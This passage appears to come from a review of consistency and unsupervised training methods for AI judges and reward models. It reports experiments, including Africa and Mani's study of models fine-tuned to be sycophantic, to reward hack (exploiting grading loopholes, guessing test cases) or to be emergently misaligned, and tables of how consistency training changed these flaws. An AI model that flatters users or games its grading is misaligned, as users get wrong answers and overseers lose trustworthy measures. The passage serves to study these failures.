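The memory term seems to matter most. Trained without it, Qwen3-8B scored 70.4 percent, slightly below the untrained model. With only the memory term and no current verdicts, it scored 72.3 percent, about as well as with human labels. Frozen votes were also more stable than live ones in the mathematics experiments by Shafayat and colleagues. Liang and colleagues report that the labels' agreement with human preferences rose from 80 to 92 percent during training, which is surprising because the rule so rarely changes a label. Removing the wrong labels barely changed the score (73.3 against 73.5 percent).

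In another variant, Liang and colleagues replaced the reward for similar critiques with one for token confidence, and Qwen3-4B's average on two benchmarks fell from 68.2 to about 65.4 percent. They think the model learned to write confident errors, but they didn't count such errors. With no critique reward, the average was 66.7 percent, so more than half of the drop came from losing the original reward and about 1.3 points came from rewarding confidence.

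### Consistency training on models with a known flaw

These benchmarks measure how well a judge agrees with people, but consistency training may also change a model's other behaviour. Africa and Mani tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four flaws, then trained them for consistency and measured the flaw again.

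| Flaw | What the test counts | Average rate before | Runs in which it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem | 78% | 43 of 174 |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting loopholes in how a task is graded | 76% | 111 of 175 |
| Emergent misalignment | Harmful answers to open questions, after training on risky financial advice | 18% | 115 of 160 |
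| Spurious correlation | Predicting a good rating because a restaurant review mentions ambiance | 40% | 86 of 173 |

Five of the seven consistency methods produce new responses for the model to imitate. The other two train the model to react the same way to a neutral prompt and a leading one, such as a question where the user suggests a wrong answer. The next table shows the average change in each flaw, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion parameters. The last row is a control in which the model imitates its own most probable response, with no selection.

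| Method | Sycophancy | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the response with the highest average token probability | +4.2 | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| Sample in three ways, keep the one a ranking model prefers | −1.7 | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 |
| Keep responses that agree across answer formats | +4.2 | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 |
| Have the model revise its own draft | +7.8 | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 |
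| Have the model score its own response (self-rewarding) | +6.0 | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 |
| Match outputs on neutral and leading prompts | +10.0 | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 |
| Match internal activations on both prompts | +18.8 | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 |
| Control | −0.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 |

Consistency training increased sycophancy but usually reduced reward hacking, although both started at almost the same rate. The rise in sycophancy is what one might expect if consistency training strengthens whatever a model already does most often, just as vote training strengthens the answer 12 on question A, but that doesn't explain the fall in reward hacking.

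Africa and Mani suggest that the key factor is how stable a behaviour is. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms, from guessing test cases to repeating a question to inflate a count. In the two 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. Larger models may exploit loopholes more consistently, but the experiment didn't test this.

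Africa and Mani also analyse methods that keep the highest-scoring of several responses. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that a response with score $s$ shows the flaw. Selection makes the flaw more common if $\eta$ rises with the score and rarer if it falls. In most of the experiments $\eta$ was nearly flat, so selection should have had little effect. They conclude that training a model to imitate its own responses changes it more than choosing among those responses does. The control supports this for reward hacking. They attribute the rise in sycophancy to selection, because the control shows no rise, but the flat curves are evidence against that too. The control also used a different sampling temperature from most of the methods, so the cause remains unclear.

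The evidence on sycophancy is weaker than the number of runs suggests. The five methods that produce new responses raised sycophancy by 4.1 points on average. The average rise for Llama-3.1-8B was 19.8 points, which would account for nearly all of the overall increase if the five smaller models count equally. Its instruction-tuned version showed no rise. The count of runs in which sycophancy didn't fall also includes runs with no change, and a model that already agrees with every wrong answer can't become more sycophantic.

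The large drops in reward hacking also call for caution, because damaged models may just be worse at finding loopholes. The two methods that match neutral and leading prompts left models with average scores of 26 and 28 percent on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test where guessing scores 25 percent.

Still, the starting model clearly matters. Africa and Mani note that Irpan and colleagues (2025) reduced sycophancy by matching activations in ordinary models. Those models usually gave honest answers to neutral prompts, so training spread the honest answers to leading prompts. If a model is already sycophantic on neutral prompts, training has no honest answers to spread. Sycophancy can also rise without self-made scores. When an outside reward model chose the responses, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average rise was just 1.5 points.

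### Labels that predict one another

The unsupervised elicitation method by Wen and colleagues, which searches for labels that a model can predict from one another, gives more reason for optimism. They illustrate it with four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

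A rule against contradictions allows only one claim in each opposing pair to be true. Labelling the second and fourth claims true gives a coherent idea of harmlessness, but labelling the first and third true is just as free of contradictions. The method rejects that labelling only because the pretrained model assigns it a lower probability, so the method relies on the model's existing idea of harm being roughly right.

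The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It always accepts changes that improve the overall score, and sometimes accepts others, mainly early on, to avoid getting stuck. Without the rule against contradictions, the search almost always gave every comparison the same label on Alpaca, a set of paired responses to everyday requests. This resembles the behavior of the policies that answered "1" to every mathematics problem.

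With the rule, a model trained on these labels agreed with the majority of four human judges on 68.0 percent of Alpaca comparisons. Training on one person's label per comparison gave 65.5 percent, and training on GPT-4o's majority verdicts gave 65.2 percent.

Wen and colleagues then used a faster version of the method to label 5,000 comparisons and train a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet. An assistant trained against it matched, on average, one trained against a reward model that had learned from human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model, rather than people, produced these scores. On RewardBench, the unsupervised reward model did worse on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels but beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6 percent.

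*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods can work. It treats coherence as a form of regularisation, a preference for simple explanations that keeps a model from fitting noise. The pretrained model defines what counts as simple, and the paper argues that it is the best available guide because it has learned from the most data. But the pretrained model can be a good guide on average and still be wrong about a particular value judgement. The experiments by Africa and Mani are compatible with those by Wen and colleagues, who started from pretrained models without a planted flaw.

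Wen and colleagues accept that their method can't teach a preference that isn't already natural to the model, and that people must still check how the model interprets a principle. Canavan and colleagues later found a further problem for values. They mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, which a good method should score near the middle. Several methods separated right from wrong solutions well, yet all gave the opinions scores about as confident as those for the mathematics. The tests used a similar method to Wen and colleagues' that needs less computation, so they don't measure exactly how the original would do.

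### What can stand in for gold labels

When no answer can be checked, researchers usually rely on a panel of people, and a majority of several judges is more reliable than one. But a panel measures what its members prefer, which may differ from what is true or wise. Wen and colleagues could check this on a task with a known answer, deciding which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60 percent of the time, while a model trained on its own mutually predictable labels was right 80 percent of the time. Experts should do better in their own fields, but they are expensive. The mathematicians who marked 200 Olympiad solutions for Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours. Experts may also disagree on questions of taste or values, however long they take.

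Scoring answers by later outcomes avoids relying on the judge's taste. A developer could record whether a forecast came true, or whether a patient followed medical advice and recovered. Such outcomes arrive too late for most training runs and depend on much besides the advice, and none of these experiments used them. They would be more practical for testing a finished reward model on old cases whose outcomes it hasn't seen.

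Planted errors have been the most useful substitute for checkable answers so far, because the researcher knows what is wrong without having to judge everything else. Canavan and colleagues added a character who agreed with one of two solutions, and most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Africa and Mani could measure sycophancy because they had planted it. A developer could insert a false claim into a good essay and see whether the reward model's score falls. This method finds only the kinds of error someone thought to plant, and natural errors may be harder to notice.

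Labels from easier tasks can also help. Canavan and colleagues trained a small classifier on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's internal states, using only simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. It ranked safe computer commands above malicious ones 87 percent of the time. When at least 99 percent of the training commands were safe, no method without labels exceeded 75 percent. But with an 8-billion-parameter model, the same classifier reached only 67 percent, and it was as overconfident about political opinions as the other methods.
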